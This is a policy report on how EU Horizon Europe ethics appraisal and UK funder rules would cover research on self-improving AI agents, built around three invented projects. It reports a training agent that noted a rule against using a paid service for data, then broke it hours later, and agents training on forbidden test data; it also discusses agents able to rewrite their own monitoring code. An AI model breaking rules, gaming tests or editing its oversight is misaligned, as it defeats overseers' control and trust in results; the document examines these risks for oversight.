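# Horizon Europe ethics appraisal and UK responsible innovation requirements for AI projects

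## The two funders and the research in question

Horizon Europe is the European Union's research and innovation funding programme for 2021 to 2027. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is a public body made up of Britain's seven research councils, the university funder Research England and the business agency Innovate UK. Both make applicants consider the ethics of their work, and how someone might misuse it, before they get a grant. The EU does this through ethics appraisal, which starts with the applicant's self-assessment and can continue with expert review and checks during the project. UKRI asks for responsible innovation, which means that researchers consider the wider effects of their work as they plan it and carry it out.

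Research ethics developed largely around experiments on people and animals, and later around personal data and dangerous biological material. Research on AI agents that rewrite their own code or train their own successors does not fit these categories well, because it may require only computers. It could still go wrong in ways a funder would want to know about beforehand.

### What the funders pay for

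Horizon Europe began with a budget of about €95.5 billion, or roughly €13.5 billion a year. It funds individual scientists through the European Research Council, training and mobility, large consortia working on set themes such as health or digital technology, and young companies. Several agencies run it for the European Commission. One of them, the European Research Executive Agency, handles the themes of culture, civil security, and food and environment, along with research infrastructure and the Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships, according to its *Research and Artificial Intelligence* page. The page also lists things the agency thinks AI can endanger, including fundamental rights, democracy, jobs, transparency and security.

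UKRI is smaller than Horizon Europe but has a broader role within its own country. It provides two-fifths of all public investment in UK research and innovation, according to its strategy for 2026 to 2031. Its plan for 2026 to 2027 sets a budget of £9,220 million, of which £3,653 million goes to curiosity-driven research, £1,924 million to government and societal priorities, £1,638 million to helping companies grow, and the rest to people, facilities and other foundations. AI is one of the priorities.

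Some of this money is awarded without a project proposal. Research England gives English universities at least £2.2 billion a year in block grants, nearly a quarter of UKRI's budget, and the universities decide how to spend it. A university that uses its block grant for an AI experiment does not apply to UKRI for that experiment, so it does not have to answer UKRI's questions for applicants. General conditions on the university may still apply.

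The United Kingdom left the EU in 2020 but has been an associated country of Horizon Europe since January 2024. British universities and companies can join and lead projects in most of the programme, with EU funding. A British group might hold a UKRI grant for an agent's software and, in the same year, belong to a European consortium that tests the agent. Each funder's rules apply to its own grant, so the group would answer two sets of questions about closely related work.

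### Funding conditions, laws and ethics committees

A funding condition binds those who accept the grant, and the funder enforces it by refusing, suspending or reclaiming the money. A law binds everyone within its scope, funded or not, and regulators and courts enforce it, but it can exempt research, as the EU's AI Act does for systems developed solely for scientific research. A university ethics committee is an internal body that mostly reviews studies with human participants or their data, and a researcher may need its approval even without outside funding. The three overlap, because a funder can make legal compliance and committee approval conditions of its grant. A project can also fall outside all three. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a coding agent that modifies its own program. They state that they needed no approval from an institutional review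 board (the North American name for an ethics committee) because the work involved no human subjects or personal data. This is an ordinary reading of such a committee's role, but it means that committee review did not cover the agent's self-modification, which was the unusual part of the work.

### Agents that improve themselves

In this field, an agent is a language model wrapped in software that lets it run commands, edit files and work through many steps. Self-improving agent research covers experiments in which an AI system, with little human direction, changes its own code, tools, training data or weights (the numbers a model learns during training), or trains a successor. Changing the software around a model takes few resources and leaves a record that people can read, while changing the weights alters the model itself in ways that are much harder to inspect.

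The Darwin Gödel Machine is the cheap kind of research. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the University of British Columbia and the Vector Institute in Canada, started with one simple coding agent and kept the underlying model frozen. In each of 80 rounds, the procedure picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent read the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own Python code. The procedure added the new version to the archive if it ran and could still edit code, and discarded it otherwise.

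The team measured improvement on two coding benchmarks. The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The team also ran a version in which the original agent did all the rewriting and never got better at it. That version improved early, but its gains then tapered off, which is decent evidence that the self-improvement mattered and the result was more than trial and error.

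To contain the agents, Zhang and colleagues ran each one in an isolated environment with a strict time limit and limited network access. They monitored the code changes and kept the full ancestry of each version so they could trace a change or roll it back. The agents could not edit the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. A Canadian research council and a national AI chairs programme helped pay for the work, so public grants already support this kind of experiment, at least in Canada.

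Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, did something similar at the University of Bristol and the company iGent AI. Their agent went from 17% to 53% on 50 SWE-bench questions over 15 rounds, at a cost of about $7,000. Here the best version so far, judged on a combination of accuracy, speed and cost, always did the next rewrite. A second language model, called the overseer, checked the running agent about every 30 seconds and could cancel it, and humans could follow every step through a web interface. The oversight mechanisms were part of the code that the agent could rewrite, which deserves more attention than it gets in the paper. Robeyns and colleagues thought their safeguards strong for a system whose weights stay fixed, but called observability alone "clearly inadequate" for systems that also update their weights.

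Agents are now training models too. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), a project based largely in Tübingen, Germany, gave commercial agents a small language model, one graphics processor, internet access and ten hours. Each agent had to find or make training data, write the training code and return a better model. The instructions named the test on which the model should improve, and the researchers scored the result on questions that the agent was not supposed to train on. The model being trained was much smaller than the one doing the training, so this was not strictly self-improvement.

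The best agent raised the small models' average score from 7.5% to 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions their own developers had trained. The untrained models reached 18.1% when the researchers gave them a few worked examples, so a good part of what the agents taught was probably how to format an answer. The agents did better on narrow targets. One trained a model to score 89% on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67% for the developer's version. These were the agents of early 2026, and stronger ones have followed.

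The agents' behaviour matters more here than their scores. The researchers banned training on test data and used another language model to look for cheating. It raised 23 flags for contaminated training data across five agents, and the highest-scoring agent had the most, with 12 in 84 runs. In one run, an agent had access to a paid AI service that it was allowed to use only for scoring. About two and a half hours in, it wrote in its log that it was not allowed to generate training data with the service. Around hour seven, after several failed attempts, it did so. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule had dropped out of the text the model could still see. Nobody had prompted any of these agents to misbehave, and the researchers concluded that such systems need careful sandboxing, meaning isolation from anything they could damage or exploit.

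Other groups have moved quickly since. *AutoTrainess* (2026), from Tsinghua University and the Chinese University of Hong Kong among others, gives agents ready-made workflows for planning, data preparation, training and evaluation. *RSI-Prime* (2026) uses records of training experiments to train the agents that run such experiments, which comes much closer to agents that improve themselves. On the software side, the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own tools during a task.

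METR, an outside evaluator with access to internal data from the AI company Anthropic, reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. Also for METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that publicly available models are rapidly getting better at the skills that AI research needs, and that those skills are getting harder to measure.

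Both findings describe companies' models, but academic groups rent the same models, so their systems improve at the same pace. When Zhang and colleagues put a newer model into their finished agent without further rewriting, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, while the original agent with the same newer model solved 19%. A grant typically runs for several years, so the system an applicant describes in the proposal may be much weaker than the one running by the second year, even if the research plan has not changed.

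### Three invented projects

The three projects below are invented to make the funders' rules easier to judge. Each is close to work that laboratories already do or could soon attempt, and each could come from a university group applying to either funder.

In the code-rewriting project, an agent in an isolated computing environment rewrites its own program, runs a set of coding tests and keeps the versions that score better. The underlying model does not change. The project has no human participants and uses no personal data. It resembles the Canadian and Bristol experiments but is the mildest of the three.

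The self-training project gives an agent internet access and a computing cluster. The agent produces training data and trains a successor on it, and the successor then runs the next round. This project too involves no human participants or personal data. It goes beyond the Tübingen experiment in the two respects that matter most for risk: the agent's own successors improve from round to round, and the project uses far more computing power than a single processor running for ten hours.

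In the automated biology project, an AI system designs proteins, has laboratory equipment make and test them, and uses the results to choose the next experiment and to improve its own methods. No human intervenes between rounds. Life scientists have long asked whether a result could be misused to cause harm, so a funder has older rules to draw on, but those rules usually assume that a person decides which experiment comes next.

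### What it means for a rule to reach a project

A rule can "reach" one of these projects in three senses. Coverage means that the project falls under the rule, scrutiny means that someone examines the project's specific risk, and power to act means that the funder can impose conditions or stop the work. A rule can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Suppose every applicant must state on a form whether the project involves AI. The self-training group ticks "yes", so its project is covered. But if the follow-up questions deal with privacy and discrimination, the group can answer them all truthfully without mentioning the project's main risk, which is that the agent has an internet connection and trains its own successors.

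Conversely, a guidance document might contain exactly the questions an expert would ask about the code-rewriting project: which parts of the program the agent can edit, whether the monitoring code is among them, and who can shut it down. If the document is only advice, an applicant can read it and change nothing. If a university funds the same project from its block grant, there may be no application to examine.

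A funder may have a clear contractual right to suspend a grant when researchers depart from the plan they submitted, but it cannot use that right unless someone in the laboratory notices the change and has a duty to report it. Grant holders usually report to funders every few months, while the Tübingen agent broke its rule about seven hours into a ten-hour run.

Reviewers can also examine the wrong part of a project. In the automated biology project, they might carefully check whether any of the proposed proteins could be toxic and approve a list of safe ones. That check would address a real risk, but they would learn little from it about what the system will make once it has revised its own methods.

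## How the EU reviews the ethics of a proposal

Two articles of Regulation 2021/695, the law that created Horizon Europe, govern the EU's ethics appraisal. Article 18 lists research that the programme may not fund. Article 19 sets out what applicants must submit and how the funder reviews it. Under the current text on EUR-Lex (2025), the EU's legal database, the bodies that award grants may depart from many other participation rules in justified cases, but not from these two articles. The European Research Council, for example, could not waive ethics review for an AI project it wanted to fund.

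### What the programme may not fund

Article 18 excludes three fields of research from funding: cloning humans for reproduction, changing human genes in ways that children could inherit, and creating human embryos purely for research or to obtain stem cells. According to the European Commission's slides *The Ethics Appraisal Scheme in Horizon Europe* (2021), the standard grant agreement also rules out any activity that destroys human embryos.

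The list does not include self-improving AI or any other kind of AI. This is only weak evidence that legislators thought self-improving AI safe, because the list also omits research on dangerous viruses, and every item on it concerns human reproduction or embryos, where national laws differ sharply.

The second part of Article 18 could matter more for AI. It bars the EU from funding research that all member states prohibit, and from funding research in a member state that forbids it. If Germany banned experiments in which an AI system trains its own successor, Horizon Europe could no longer fund them there, without any change to the Regulation.

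If a proposal includes a forbidden activity, scientific evaluators take the activity's removal into account in their score, and the funder waits until grant preparation to decide whether to change the project or reject it. Karatzas explains this process in *Horizon Europe Research Ethics*, slides from his time as head of the Commission's research ethics sector.

### What applicants submit

Under Article 19, applicants must provide a self-assessment that covers "all the foreseeable ethics issues" in the project's aims, conduct and likely impact. If the self-training group could foresee its agent breaking an instruction, as the Tübingen agent did, the group would have to discuss this even if no box on the form covered it. The article also calls for particular attention to proportionality, privacy, personal data, physical and mental integrity, non-discrimination, the environment and human health.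 It does not list researchers' control of an AI system, though losing that control could damage several of the things it does list.

Applicants also declare that the project has a purely civil purpose and that they will follow the European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity. They confirm that they will do none of the excluded research and that any work outside the EU would be legal in at least one member state.

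The ethics issues table in the application form is a list of yes-or-no questions. The University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026) lists its nine categories, from human embryos and personal data to environment, health and safety, plus the potential misuse of results, which cuts across the others. AI became a category in 2021. Applicants who answer "yes" to any question must write the self-assessment, which has two sections currently limited to 5,000 characters (roughly 800 words) each, and can add more in an annex. The table covers all three test projects because each develops or uses AI, so its applicants would have to answer "yes".

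The European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* suggests that applicants appoint an ethics advisor, or a board of experts from different backgrounds, for projects with significant or complex issues, such as potential misuse. The funder can also require an advisor or board.

### Screening by two experts

Every applicant fills in the table, but most proposals never reach an ethics reviewer. Scientific evaluators rank the proposals first, and ethics experts then look only at those on the main list, which the budget can fund, and the reserve list, which supplies replacements. *Ethics Appraisal Procedure* (Fernandez-Ranada, 2026), a Commission presentation from March 2026, shows that this order still applied then.

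A quick check may come first, in which at least two evaluators, sometimes the funder's own staff, use a short version of the table to clear proposals that raise no issues. Two outside ethics experts carry out the full screening. They read the table, the self-assessment and the full research plan, according to the European Commission's *Ethics in Horizon Europe* (2022), a set of training slides for reviewers. They do not have to accept the applicants' own account, and the plan may reveal a risk that the applicants left out of their self-assessment.

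For AI projects, the scientific evaluators must also judge whether the proposed system is technically robust, which includes its resistance to attack, fallback plans and general safety. According to Karatzas, this judgement counts towards the score for scientific excellence, and the ethics experts then take it into account. This may be the best point in the process to examine how a self-training agent will be contained, because the scientific evaluators are more likely to understand the engineering.

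The time for screening is short. The funder must tell applicants the result within five months of the deadline and sign the grants within eight, and screening has to fit inside that period. The Regulation sets no minimum time for reading a proposal. In an exercise in the 2022 training, reviewers had at most 30 minutes to read a case and write their individual reports before discussing it. Real reviews may well take longer, but half an hour is little time to work out what an unfamiliar agent can do.

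Screeners can clear the proposal, send it to a fuller assessment, or clear it on condition that the project appoints an independent ethics advisor or board, or undergoes a check while it is running. They cannot refuse it themselves.

When a project appoints an ethics advisor, the advisor must remain independent and report to the funder, but the researchers remain responsible for complying with the rules.

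### The risk-based approach

Under Horizon 2020, the previous programme, screeners could write specific requirements into the grant contract, such as submitting a copy of an ethics committee's approval. Since 2021 they only flag the issues. The Commission calls this approach "risk-based" and "trust-based". Researchers handle familiar issues under existing law and keep the paperwork on file, while experts concentrate on the difficult cases. The European Research Council expects most of its grants to raise only familiar issues, according to its *Ethics guidance*, and no longer makes those researchers submit their documents.

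There was a good case for the change. *Ethics appraisal procedure in 79,670 Marie Skłodowska-Curie proposals* (De Waele, Wizel and colleagues, 2021), a study of EU fellowships and training grants, found that personal data was among the issues reviewers flagged most often. It warned of "overkills" in ethics requirements for personal data, which data protection law already covers.

The change is harder to defend for research with no established rules. In its training slides, the European Commission instructs screeners to add no comments or recommendations when they clear a proposal, apart from a comment box for "other ethics issues" and the reasons for any advisor or check. Suppose a screener thinks the code-rewriting project is fine but would be safer if the agent could not edit its own monitoring code. Under the old system, she could have made that a requirement. Now she cannot make it binding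 unless she sends the whole project to assessment.

A project's ethics self-assessment is binding because it becomes part of the grant agreement, along with the declarations. The group must keep any specific promise it makes there, such as keeping its AI agent off the internet. Writing only that it will "follow best practice" commits it to very little, and clearance at screening adds no specific obligations.

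### The fuller assessment

An assessment is a closer review by a panel of outside experts. The panel had five or more members according to the 2021 slides, and four or more according to Fernandez-Ranada in March 2026. It uses the full issues table and can ask applicants for more information. Projects that use human embryos or embryonic stem cells go to assessment automatically, and others go if screeners judge their issues "serious or complex".

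The panel can set specific requirements. In one example from the European Commission's 2021 slides, the applicant must explain whether the study will use non-human primates, justify their use, and put the answer in the grant agreement before signing. A panel could likewise require the self-training group to list the sites its agent may visit, or to name the person who can shut the agent down. Some requirements must be met before signing, others during the project. Because this takes time, the funder is allowed to exceed the eight-month limit for projects under assessment.

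A panel can clear the proposal, clear it with requirements, request more information or call for a second assessment. Only a second assessment can lead to refusal, and the Commission reserves it for exceptional cases where the first panel cannot write a suitable list of requirements. Article 19 requires the funder to reject or terminate a project once it has established that the project is ethically unacceptable.

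### Which test projects would go to assessment

The Commission's criteria for serious or complex ethics issues include research that could cause significant harm to the public or the environment, research that is the subject of widespread ethical debate, and "grave doubts" about whether the researchers can manage the risks. A high risk of misuse without adequate safeguards and a serious lack of awareness of the key ethical issues also qualify. So does a project that may raise issues "at scale" because of the high-risk technologies it involves, even though reaching that scale could mean success for the applicants.

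The examples under AI are narrower: disproportionate surveillance, social scoring or psychological profiling, and systems that could do significant social or environmental damage, for instance to democracy or the labour market. The last covers "plausible alternative uses" as well as intended ones. None describes an agent that changes itself, but the list is not exhaustive and reviewers decide case by case.

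Screeners can settle many cases with two rules of thumb from the training slides. First, standard practices with a clear legal and ethical framework do not need an assessment, because local and national bodies can deal with them. Second, in borderline cases, an advisor or a later check is enough if the applicants have addressed the issues well. Otherwise, the proposal goes to assessment.

The code-rewriting project would probably not be sent for further ethics review, because its agent is isolated and the underlying model never changes. Self-improving AI is widely debated, and a strict reviewer could raise this, but the debate is mostly about systems that are far more powerful or less contained. If the group describes its isolation and monitoring clearly, the project is borderline at most and does not need further review under the second rule of thumb.

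The self-training project should go to ethics assessment. Its agent is online and nobody has tested the successors, so a failure could affect people outside the laboratory. The standard-practice exception does not apply, since there is no settled legal and ethical framework for letting an agent train its successors. The project could still miss assessment for two reasons. The screeners may be specialists in medical or data ethics who see a computing project without human participants and do not examine it further. Or the group's self-assessment may be so confident that the reviewers treat the case as borderline and well managed, and ask only for an advisor.

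The proposal might also go to the panel for a less relevant reason. The Commission lists "web-crawling" among its data protection examples of intrusive methods, and a reviewer could reasonably doubt that an agent collecting training data from the internet will avoid personal data. The panel would then be reviewing the right project but might spend its time on privacy. Members could also raise containment if they thought of it.

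The automated biology project is the most likely of the three to be referred for further ethics review. Reviewers know that proteins can be toxic, and their list includes both significant harm to the public and misuse. A separate security procedure covers biological weapons and terrorism, so the ethics panel might not consider the most alarming risks. The group could also argue that protein engineering is standard practice under existing biosafety rules. That is a decent argument for the laboratory work, but not for running repeated rounds without a human. A good panel would require a person to approve each new batch of proteins, but a less attentive one would ask only for the biosafety permits.

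Ethics review would add the most for the self-training project, but how closely that project is scrutinised depends heavily on which two people read it.

### How the reviews have turned out

The best figures come from Horizon 2020, before AI had its own category. De Waele and colleagues used the funder's records to analyse in detail 79,067 Marie Skłodowska-Curie proposals from 2014 to 2020. Experts screened 14,725 of them. About 28% of those received clearance and 56% received clearance with conditions, while the records for 16% were incomplete. One proposal received "no clearance". Experts called for a later ethics check on 458 of the screened proposals, or 3.1%.

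Reviewers seem to do more than approve proposals automatically, even though they refused only one of nearly 15,000. In 2,721 cases, they imposed conditions even though the applicants had declared no ethics issues. Refusals would be rare if reviewers mostly fixed problems in proposals instead of rejecting them. But De Waele and colleagues could not clearly identify which proposals went on to the fuller assessment, so they could not count the assessments, and the refusal figure may be incomplete. They also had no record of whether anyone carried out the recommended checks, or what the checks found.

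The data on what reviewers looked for is more worrying. Over the seven years, experts flagged personal data 6,748 times and potential misuse 195 times. Part of the gap exists because far more projects handle personal data than produce something dangerous. Still, the average reviewer had a lot of practice assessing the use of personal data and very little assessing misuse.

*Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* (Buljan, Pina and Marušić, 2021) covers 8,482 proposals on the main lists, from Marie Skłodowska-Curie calls in 2016 to 2019 and European Research Council calls in 2017 to 2019. Of these, 58% received conditional clearance. In that group, applicants identified about 8,000 ethics issues and experts found about 18,300. The gap was widest in the physical sciences and engineering (including computing), where experts found more than three times as many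 issues as applicants did. This is a concern because the system now relies more heavily on what applicants write.

The two funders also applied the procedure differently. The median European Research Council proposal with conditions received eight requirements, compared with three for an individual Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowship. The Council wanted 74% of its requirements met before the grant was signed, compared with under 1% for the fellowships and training networks. It required an ethics advisor for 14.9% of its proposals with conditions, compared with 1.2% for the Marie Skłodowska-Curie grants. Buljan and colleagues thought the type of research or the organisation of the reviews might explain these differences, but had no evidence about which approach worked better.

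Neither study can show whether the reviewers were right. Buljan and colleagues treated the experts' judgement as the gold standard and did not see the proposals themselves. Neither team gave the same proposal to several panels, which would be a proper test of consistency. Both teams included staff of the EU agency that runs part of the process, which gave them access to the data but means they were not fully independent.

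These percentages do not apply to Horizon Europe, because screeners no longer write requirements. The workload is still large. Applicants submitted 148,884 eligible proposals between 2021 and 2025, and the programme had selected 21,329 for funding by January 2026, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission publishes report on Research and Technological Development Activities in 2025* (2026). These totals do not show how many proposals went to assessment or how many failed it.

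### What outsiders can see

Article 19 requires the Commission and the funding bodies to be transparent about their ethics procedures while keeping the content of the reviews confidential. In practice, people can find out how a panel works but may have to sue to read the review of a particular project.

The leading case concerns iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project that tested a "video lie detector" for use on travellers at borders. Patrick Breyer, a digital rights activist and member of the European Parliament, asked the European Research Executive Agency for documents on the technology's ethics, legality and results. The agency withheld many of them to protect commercial interests, and Breyer sued in March 2019.

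He won in part in December 2021, when the EU's General Court ruled that the agency could not keep the documents, including the ethical and legal evaluation, completely secret (EU Reporter, *Transparency lawsuit against secret EU surveillance research*, 2021). The agency then released many of them, some in full and some redacted, according to Patrick Breyer's *Breyer’s lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research*.

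But where publication would harm the companies involved, the court put their commercial interests above the public's interest in knowing. ARTICLE 19 reports in *EU: Court denies full transparency about emotion recognition* that the court based its reasoning partly on the work being at an early stage. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected Breyer's appeal on 7 September 2023, according to *Breyer Case*, a summary by the law firm DeBandt.

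The early-stage argument does not suit research whose risk lies in the experiment itself. EDRi's *European court supports transparency in risky EU border tech experiments* quotes the lawyer Petra Molnar making a similar point about border technology, that experimental systems already harm people. With a self-training agent, the early stage may be exactly when outside experts could help, since they could spot a weakness in the containment before the first run. Breyer waited two years and nine months for his first ruling and about four and a half years for the last. An outsider worried about an agent would probably get the general ethical evaluation without the technical details, long after the agent had finished running.

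### Ethics review after 2027

In July 2025, the Commission proposed a successor programme for 2028 to 2034 that would shorten the period for preparing grant agreements. In a consultation on simplification by IGLO (2025), a network of research liaison offices in Brussels, participants opposed shortening this period, and many wanted more flexibility instead.

A shorter period would matter for ethics because applicants use that time to rewrite their plans to satisfy a panel. At present, a project under assessment can overrun the deadline. If the new law keeps that exception, the hardest cases would lose little time, and the pressure would fall on screening, where reviewers identify those cases. The proposal becomes law only when the European Parliament and the Council of member states adopt it. Grants under the present programme remain subject to Articles 18 and 19.

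## What the EU's artificial intelligence questions ask

The EU application form has one question about artificial intelligence, which is whether the activity involves developing, deploying or using it. Applicants who answer "yes" must explain in the self-assessment whether this could raise "ethical concerns related to human rights and values", and how they will deal with them. The AI entry in the Slovak Academy of Sciences' *Ethics Issues table*, a copy of the EU form, contains nothing else. The same form has eight questions on personal data.

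The form refers applicants to a guide, *How to complete your ethics self-assessment*, dated 13 July 2021. In it, the European Commission adds four follow-up questions for Horizon Europe, on discrimination, human decisions, harm to society or the environment, and any other issues the AI raises. The form has no boxes for these questions, so an applicant can submit it without answering them one by one.

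The 2021 version of the guide is still in use. Fernandez-Ranada presented it as the reference in March 2026, and the University of Ljubljana cited it a month later. The guide describes the EU's AI Act as a proposal awaiting adoption, though the Act has since become law.

According to the University of Ljubljana, every ethics report on a proposal includes a standard clause requiring grant holders to follow the Commission's guide for each issue that applies to them. This makes the guide more binding than the Commission's description of it as "no more than a 'how to' guide" suggests. A group that skipped the follow-up questions in its application may therefore still have to provide the documents that go with them.

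Dublin City University's *Guiding Questions for Self-Assessment on Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research* (2024) contains a similar checklist for the university's own ethics committee, with five yes-or-no questions based on the EU guide.

### What each "yes" requires

The guide sets out what applicants must explain in the proposal and which documents they must supply or keep on file.

| Question | Explanation in the proposal | Documents |
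|---|---|---|
| Does the activity involve developing, deploying or using AI? | How people will learn that they are dealing with AI, what it can do and how it reaches decisions (if relevant); steps against bias; respect for fundamental rights; potential ethics risks and measures to reduce them | Detailed risk assessment with a mitigation plan, and ethics approvals (both if relevant) |
| Could the system stigmatise people or discriminate against them? | Measures against bias, discrimination and stigma | None listed |
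| Does the system interact with, replace or influence human decision-making? | How humans will keep meaningful control over the most important aspects; how affected people will know that AI plays a role | Information sheets and consent forms (if relevant) |
| Could it have negative social or environmental effects, through intended applications or "plausible alternative uses"? | Why the project needs this technology; the ethics risks; measures to limit harm from the research phase until after deployment | For serious or complex cases, an algorithmic or human rights impact assessment |
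| Does the AI raise other ethical issues, such as covert or deceptive AI, addictive AI or lifelike humanoid robots? | How the project will address them and reduce the risks | Detailed risk assessment with a mitigation plan |

For a self-improving agent, the most useful document is the detailed risk assessment. An ordinary AI project needs one only "if relevant", but a project with issues under "other", the vaguest question, always needs one. But applicants can keep the assessment on file, so reviewers may decide without seeing it.

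The risk assessment must cover development, deployment and the period after deployment. These stages suit a product that a team builds and then releases. In the self-training project, the agent already acts on the internet during development, and the group may never deploy anything.

The same guide also applies to the European Defence Fund, a separate programme in which the Commission asks directly about autonomy. Applicants who use AI in a weapon must state whether they can establish which functions are autonomous, and explain how humans will keep meaningful control. Horizon Europe applicants must explain human control only if the system affects human decisions.

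### The requirements behind the questions

The questions are based on seven requirements for trustworthy AI, which an independent expert group drew up for the Commission. Most of them protect people who use a system or are affected by it. Privacy and data governance covers personal data and the quality of data in general. Fairness means avoiding bias and making systems usable by people with different abilities. Transparency requires developers to document their data and processes and to be open about a system's limits. Societal and environmental well-being includes energy use and effects on jobs, the media and elections.

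The guide presents human oversight mainly as a way to protect people's freedom to make their own decisions, although it sounds closer to the problem of a self-improving agent. Its examples are recommendation systems, predictive algorithms and tools for diagnosing disease. The Commission accepts oversight in which a person approves each decision ("human in the loop"), watches the system and steps in when necessary ("on the loop"), or controls whether and how anyone uses it ("in command"). A group could meet this requirement as the guide describes it without mentioning whether anyone watches its agent during an overnight run.

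Accountability is more demanding, because developers must be able to explain how and why a system has particular characteristics. The code-rewriting group could largely meet this requirement by logging every change, because people can read code. The self-training group would have to explain the behaviour of a model that another model trained, using data the other model selected. Nobody can yet do this reliably, so a reviewer who took the requirement literally could reasonably ask how the group plans to try.

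The remaining requirement is technical robustness and safety. In the guide, the Commission says that applicants "must demonstrate" it and that systems must be dependable and "resilient to changes", but does not discuss systems that cause those changes.

### The check on technical robustness

Robustness is the requirement closest to containment, and the Commission has cut back the check on it. When the programme began, scientific evaluators judged the robustness of proposed AI systems as part of their score for excellence. According to the European Commission's *Horizon Europe Proposal Evaluation* (2025), the standard briefing for evaluators, applicants under the 2025 and later work programmes (the documents that set out each period's calls) must demonstrate robustness, and evaluators assess it, only when the topic requires it.

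The same applied to individual fellowships, according to a June 2025 answer on the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions blog (*PF*, 2025). Applicants no longer had to address robustness under excellence, but they still had to answer the AI question and explain the implications in the ethics section.

The Commission did not restore the check in the forms for 2026 and 2027. It updated its evaluators' briefing in December 2025, after adopting the new work programme, and kept the exemption. *Simplification in Horizon Europe* (Vergara, 2026), a Commission presentation from July, confirmed that the excellence criterion was unchanged. The new forms also give applicants less room to discuss risk. The standard limit for research projects fell from 45 pages to 40, and applicants no longer have to explain their project's general scientific, economic and societal impacts.

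Dropping the check makes sense for most projects. A historian who uses a language model to transcribe letters should not have to write about how well it resists attack. Unfortunately, the same default applies to a group that builds an agent to train its own successors. The old definition suited that group well, since under it a system should cope with failures and report them, in proportion to the risk.

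The Commission could bring the check back for a particular call by writing it into the topic, without changing the law. This would not work for individual fellowships or European Research Council grants, where researchers choose their own subjects.

The European Commission also tells scientific evaluators that they need not comment on ethics. So unless the topic mentions robustness, these evaluators, who are the most likely to understand a containment plan, have no specific duty to assess it. The 2021 guide still requires applicants to demonstrate robustness, but they would do so in the ethics self-assessment, which the ethics reviewers assess.

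### Ethics by design

"Ethics by design" is a method for building ethical requirements into an AI system from the start. Dainow and Brey (2021) describe it in *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence*, a note that the European Commission asked a panel of experts to prepare. The Commission's *HE Programme Guide* (2025) lists the note under guidance for particular fields. The method is voluntary and the note is not official EU guidance, although it often uses the word "MUST" in capitals. The published version includes what look like a reviewer's comments, one of which starts "Can we think of adding requirements on data trusts".

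Dainow and Brey divide development into six phases: setting objectives, specifying requirements, high-level design, collecting data, building the system in detail, and testing it. In each phase, developers check their work against the ethical principles. They can repeat phases or take them in a different order.

Much of the advice would help with a self-improving agent, and a careful group could turn it into a decent safety plan for the code-rewriting project. Developers should document how they will detect undesirable effects, stop them and prevent them from recurring. Humans must be able to oversee and control the system unless the developers give compelling reasons why this is unnecessary. Where relevant, the system should keep logs that people can read, and outsiders should be able to audit both the system and how its developers built it. Dainow and Brey also recommend a risk assessment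 that covers unintended uses and consequences and is updated regularly during development.

The method works less well for the self-training project because it assumes that people develop the system. In this project, the agent collects the data, builds the next system and may also test it. A checklist for developers protects nobody in those phases unless the group stops the process after each round so that a person can go through the list.

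Dainow and Brey also scale many of their recommendations to the type of research, from basic science to work nearly ready for the market. That is reasonable when most of the danger comes from deploying a system. But research on self-improving agents is often basic research in which the experiment itself is risky, so a group could apply the method lightly and still follow the advice.

### The 2026 note on fundamental rights

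Since 2021, the guide has called for an algorithmic or human rights impact assessment in serious or complex cases, but its AI section does not explain how to do one. Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, provides a method for assessing how an AI project could affect people's fundamental rights. The note, from May 2026, includes separate questionnaires for researchers and reviewers, a set of examples and a worked case. Mantelero aligned the method with the AI Act's rules on fundamental rights impact assessments.

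This note is not official guidance either, and it creates no obligations. It also warns that reviewers may well assess very similar proposals differently, so applicants who follow the method cannot count on a particular result.

Mantelero observes that EU ethics review has traditionally not focused on fundamental rights. His examples include medical AI that works worse for under-represented groups, and companion robots that pass on values to children. Assessing a system's effects on rights could help the self-training group if its agent collects personal data, or if the group plans to release a successor to the public. It would help the code-rewriting group much less, because that project could affect no one's rights unless its agent gets out of its isolated environment, a risk for engineers to assess.

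### Filling in the questions for two projects

Suppose the code-rewriting and self-training groups both go beyond the form and answer all the questions in the guide. The last line of the table covers "other ethics issues", a separate item on the form that is not limited to AI.

| Question | Code-rewriting project | Self-training project |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI involved? | Yes | Yes |
| Could it discriminate? | No, the agent only writes code for tests | Yes, a successor could pick up stereotypes from web text |
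| Does it affect human decisions? | Probably "no" | Probably "no", though the agent takes over research decisions |
| Could it harm society or the environment? | Arguably yes, since better coding agents could affect programmers' jobs | Yes, for the same reason and because of the cluster's energy use |
| Does the AI raise other issues? | Probably "no" | Should be "yes", but "no" is easy to defend |
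| Are there other ethics issues? | Probably "no" | Should be "yes", but "no" is easy to defend |

The first "yes" obliges the code-rewriting group to write something under each heading in the guide. It could state that the project has no participants or end users, and that the selection procedure keeps whichever version scores better. It could add that bias is not a concern because the tests contain no information about people, and that the experiment limits nobody's rights. On risks, it could say that the agent could damage files and will therefore run in isolation. On jobs, it could say that it is studying a research prototype and will publish its findings. These answers would be honest and could fit in a few hundred words, but a reviewer would still not know whether the agent can edit its own monitoring code.

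The self-training group has more to write. It would have to describe how it will filter personal data out of web pages, test each successor for bias and limit the cluster's energy use, and justify why it needs this technology at all. All of this is worth doing, but it would fill much of the self-assessment. The group could answer every question fully without listing the websites its agent may visit, saying whether the agent can copy itself to another machine, or naming the person who approves a successor before it takes over.

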